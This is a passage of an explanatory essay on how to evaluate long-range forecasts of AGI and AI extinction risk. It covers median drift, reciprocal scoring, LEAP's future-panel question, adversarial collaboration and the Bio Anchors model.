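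Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. Their median is always about 13.5 years away, so each year without AGI moves the median date one year later. Their forecast is consistent, even though the repeated delays can look like excuses. Their *expected* wait is 20 years. Each year there is a 95% chance that the expected date moves one year later and a 5% chance that AGI arrives 19 years earlier than expected, so the average change is zero.

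This defence fails for a forecaster who put nearly all the probability on a few years that have since passed without the event, because that forecast gave a very low probability to what happened. A judge therefore needs the whole distribution to tell rational revisions from repeated failure, but many forecasters publish only a median.

Lewis also warns against crediting forecasters just because the crowd later moved towards them. Suppose the crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a bolder forecaster says 99%. Nine happen, so the crowd moves towards the bolder forecast nine times out of ten. But the bolder forecaster's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090. As AI progress has accelerated, many people have moved towards the *AI 2027* group's shorter dates, but this alone doesn't show that the group was well calibrated.

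Changes in group forecasts are even harder to interpret. Metaculus combines the forecasts of whoever takes part, so its date can move when new people join even if nobody changes their mind. Its AGI date moved earlier around some of the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied and later around others, so at least the direction was not obvious in advance. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, but its results can also differ between surveys because different people answered.

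LEAP partly avoids this by surveying the same people again. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single rise is not a concern, but further rises in most later surveys would suggest that the panel was reacting too slowly.

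### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters a score immediately, by comparing their forecasts with those of another skilled group. One way to write it is

score = −(f − m)²

where f is a person's forecast and m is the other group's median. The other group is scored in the same way. Alexander explains the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural place to meet, since the teams have no other way to coordinate.

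Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a rule that paid for accuracy. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try hard, but weaker evidence that it works for forecasts about 2100, because nobody can yet check whether trying hard makes such distant forecasts accurate.

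In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using the method to judge explanations, policies for reducing risk, and the usefulness of early questions, none of which has a simple right answer that a later event would reveal.

The score's main weakness is that it can't detect an error everyone shares. Suppose everyone in two groups privately puts a risk at 10% but expects the others to say 3%. They will all write 3% and get perfect scores. They would also get perfect scores if they all sincerely believed 3% and the right answer was 10%.

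In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. This is weak evidence that the risks are low. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with typical views can predict the group well without knowing more about the risk than others do. If typical estimates were low, people with high estimates would tend to do badly at predicting the group's views, even if they were right about the risk.

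A question's wording could also shift everyone's answers in the same direction. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the tournament had not tested it.

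The choice of reference group matters too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. About half the experts also dropped out. Predicting this group's forecasts would produce a different answer from predicting those of a random sample of AI researchers. A sensible precaution is to use several reference groups with different backgrounds and report all the results.

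### Letting a future panel decide

LEAP's question about AGI is whether more than half of its panel will vote, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In spring 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving. Assuming it arrives, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median year of 2047. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving, though people often quote it as the experts' overall median. Multiplying the 80% chance of arrival by the 50% conditional chance gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional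 probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), or about 2057 if we interpolate between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions.

A vote has one big advantage over reciprocal scoring: the panel of 2050 will have seen the AI of 2050, so real events can correct mistakes that forecasters share today. But forecasters have to wait until then for their scores, and they have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Future members could be too impressed by a system that does well in demonstrations, or could keep raising their standards as AI improves. The organisers will also have replaced many of the panel's members by then. As with the panel's earlier three-scenario question, the forecast is not quite the probability of the event itself.

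Neither method works for extinction forecasts the way ordinary scoring works for other forecasts. If humanity died out, no panel would be left to vote, and a reward paid in 2100 means little to most people alive now.

### Looking for early disagreements

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and say beforehand how each result would change their minds. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this for long-range forecasting, because both sides can otherwise explain away almost any result. Tetlock et al. (2025) tried it with AI risk in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

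In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed greatly about extinction, so results on those indicators could do little to settle the dispute. Few people changed their minds during months of debate, even though the tournament paid participants for persuading others. Some blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to near-strangers and often waited a week for a reply.

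Even a question on which the two sides differ may not bring them much closer. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives extinction from AI a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. They agree to watch for some alarming event before 2030:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of the event | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 4% | 26 points |
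| Risk if it doesn't | 13.3% | 0.7% | 12.7 points |

Both forecasters are coherent, and the event matters a lot to each one's forecast. If it doesn't happen, two thirds of the difference between them remains. If it does happen, the difference grows in percentage points, although the concerned forecaster's estimate falls from 20 times the sceptic's to 7.5 times. Real questions are usually less informative. In McCaslin and colleagues' work on conditional trees, the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

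The deeper disagreement may be about which kind of reasoning to trust. One commenter on the tournament thought its two sides differed less about when AI would arrive than about whether to trust the *inside view* (reasoning from the details of the case) or the *outside view* (reasoning from what usually happens in similar cases). Neither a new benchmark result nor another survey of the same superforecasters can settle that. In March 2024, when superforecasters had again given low estimates of AI risk, Astral Codex Ten argued against lowering one's own estimate every time they repeated the same view. That is right unless the superforecasters have learned something new in between.

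### The record of older technology forecasts

In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more by scoring old ones. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, because most were too vague to score or hard to check, and few forecasters had said how confident they were.

His examples, in the full study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, include a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon is harder to score because the result depends on whether the average includes old cars still on the road. Without a stated probability, even a clearly correct forecast can't show whether the forecaster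 was well calibrated.

Open Philanthropy also warns that people may stop measuring a quantity before its forecast comes due. AI forecasts already have this problem. METR's older tasks can no longer measure the best models, only three years after GPT-4 came out. A forecast for 2050 should therefore name a fallback measure, or someone who will choose one.

Forecasts based on an explicit model are more useful to judge because other people can check the inputs long before the final date. Bio Anchors, a model Cotra published in 2020, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when it would become affordable, with a median date of 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the date to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes how John Crox then compared Davidson's model with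 Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. By then, Alexander thought even 2043 seemed late.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model from 2020 predicts effective computing power will grow by half an order of magnitude a year and reach the level needed for AGI, 16.5 orders of magnitude above the starting point, in 2053. If the first five years of data show growth of a full order of magnitude a year, and this continues, the same model gives 2036. Forecasters can therefore correct the growth rate, one of the model's two inputs, after five years instead of thirty-three. The check doesn't show whether the other input, the 16.5 orders of magnitude required, was right, and this may remain unknown until AGI arrives.
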